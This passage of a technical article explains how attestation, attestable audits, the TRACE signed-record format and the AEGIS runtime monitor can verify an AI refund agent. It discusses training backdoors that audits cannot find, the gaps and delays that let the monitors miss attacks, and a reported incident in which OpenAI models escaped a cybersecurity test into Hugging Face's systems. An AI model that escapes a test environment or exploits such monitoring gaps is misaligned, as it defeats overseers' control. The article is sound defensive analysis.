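*A* = Sign(*m*, scope, findings, date)

The payment processor compares the *m* in this statement with the one in the agent's quote. If they match, the findings apply to the code the machine loaded, and the payment processor never sees the source. A key service such as dstack's can enforce this check automatically.

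An audit replaces trust in the retailer with trust in the auditor, who may be careless or may want to keep a paying client. The audit report also covers only one exact version, so a retailer that edits its system prompt twice a week would need about 100 audits a year. Measuring each part separately would let the auditor examine only the part that changed, but a harmless-looking edit to the prompt may have a bad effect when combined with a tool definition that the auditor approved months ago.

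### Attestable audits

Reading code reveals little about a language model's judgement, so an auditor also has to test the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed attestable audits for this purpose in 2025. As Bicakci describes the method, an auditor runs safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) on a model inside a TEE. The signed result lets outsiders verify which model was tested, under which conditions, and that nobody changed the scores, without having to trust the auditor's staff or computers. According to Jin and colleagues, the method also assures users that the model they are talking to passed the tests.

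A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then give customers a cheaper or less careful one. Checking that the model in use matches the tested one is a strong safeguard against such undisclosed replacements, provided the provider runs the model in a TEE and supplies the evidence.

A passed test is still limited evidence of good behaviour. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 passes and no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a retailer with 1,000 refund conversations a day, that would still allow up to about ten bad decisions daily.

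The calculation also assumes that real messages resemble the test questions, but a person trying to cheat the agent will look for messages that the tests missed. A benchmark of the model alone does not cover the refund agent's prompt, memory and tools, so the retailer would want to test the complete agent.

Even a thorough audit may miss some faults. One example is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody introduces during training, typically so that only a particular input triggers it. Allen and colleagues point out that there is no generally effective way to find one, even with access to the model's weights. They conclude that a hash of the weights lets users confirm that they have the authentic model, but doesn't make the model trustworthy. If the model already had a backdoor when it was audited, its hash would still match.

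### TRACE: a signed record of policies and tool calls

Another approach is to sign a record of what the agent did as well as what it loaded. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard format for such records. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The foundation took over governance of TRACE in August. TRACE is unrelated to Caulfield and colleagues' similarly named system.

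The project's page on PyPI, a public library of software packages, includes a sample record describing an agent that processes payments (*TRACE v0.1*, 2026). The table shows how the record's main fields would apply to the refund agent.

| What the record contains | For the refund agent | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and digest of the weights | Which model judged the claim | Whether its judgement was sound |
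| Hardware type and measurement | Which code the machine loaded | Whether that code has a flaw |
| Digest of the policy, and whether the system enforces it | h1, with enforcement switched on | Whether the policy covers repeated refunds |
| A label for the data, such as "confidential" | How the retailer classified the order record | Whether somebody chose the right label |
| Digest of the tool calls, and their number | For example, one order lookup and seven payments | Whether the payments were justified |
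| How developers built the software | Which build system produced the agent | Whether the source code was safe |
| A verifier's verdict | A positive result and the verifier's name | Whether the verifier's rules were strict enough |

The link between the policy and the tool calls is the most useful part for an auditor because it supplies the policy digest missing from Agent Trust Infrastructure's log. The record would also cover the seven payments, but the auditor would need the full list of tool calls as well as its digest to recognise them. The hardware's signature makes the list hard to forge, but a person or another program still has to decide that seven payments on one order are suspicious.

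A signature alone is not enough to support some fields. The sample record names an Anthropic model and includes a digest of its weights, but a retailer that calls such a model over the internet can't compute that digest and has to get it from Anthropic. The project's software applies policies when the agent calls its tools, so a payment made another way might not appear in the list.

A verifier also has to check that a record is recent. The sample record has a time of issue but no nonce. Its time of issue is in June 2025, while the address of its entry in the public registry contains a date in June 2026. The mismatch is probably a typo in an illustration, but a verifier that compared the two dates should reject the record.

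TRACE is still at version 0.1, which its developers warn may change in ways that break existing software. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. That suggests interest, but automatic build systems often download the same package many times, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents use TRACE. It is also unclear who will lead the technical work. The original announcements named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of it.

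OPAQUE's announcement (2026) cites the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its account describes safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced and an unexpected way out of the test environment, but doesn't mention altered agent code. The incident is therefore a better argument for recording actions than for comparing code digests.

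### AEGIS: comparing actions with an authorised job

AEGIS, Li and colleagues' system for supercomputers, checks an agent's actions against a profile of rules for its job. The profile can also limit how much data the agent may send and specify whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

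The collector on each computer watches six kinds of request to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network address or starting a program. By default, it sends the verifier a signed report every second with the agent's accesses, the amount of data it moved and a hash of its process state. For lesser violations, the verifier can slow the agent down or cut off its access to shared files instead of stopping the job.

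In AEGIS's tests, Li and colleagues started each attack halfway between two reports, so the detection delay on this timetable was about half a second. With a report every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds. The agents typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before they were detected. Even 50 bytes is enough for a password or a short signing key.

The results depended heavily on what each profile covered. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks. With a minimal profile that restricted only file locations, it missed all four. They also ran six harmless jobs totalling 42 actions and got no false alarms. By the same 3/*n* estimate, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, which would be a nuisance on a busy system.

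Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. AEGIS can use a language model to write a profile from a description of the job, but they recommend that a person review the profile where security matters most. Without that review, the profile could permit an action that it should forbid.

For the refund agent, a profile could forbid connections to unknown addresses and stop the agent from editing its policy file. But AEGIS would probably miss the seven payments, because they use an approved tool and go to an approved address. The collector also records only how many bytes the agent sends, not the amounts inside an encrypted message. A limit on total refunds per order therefore has to go in the policy file or at the payment processor, where the program enforcing it can read the amounts.
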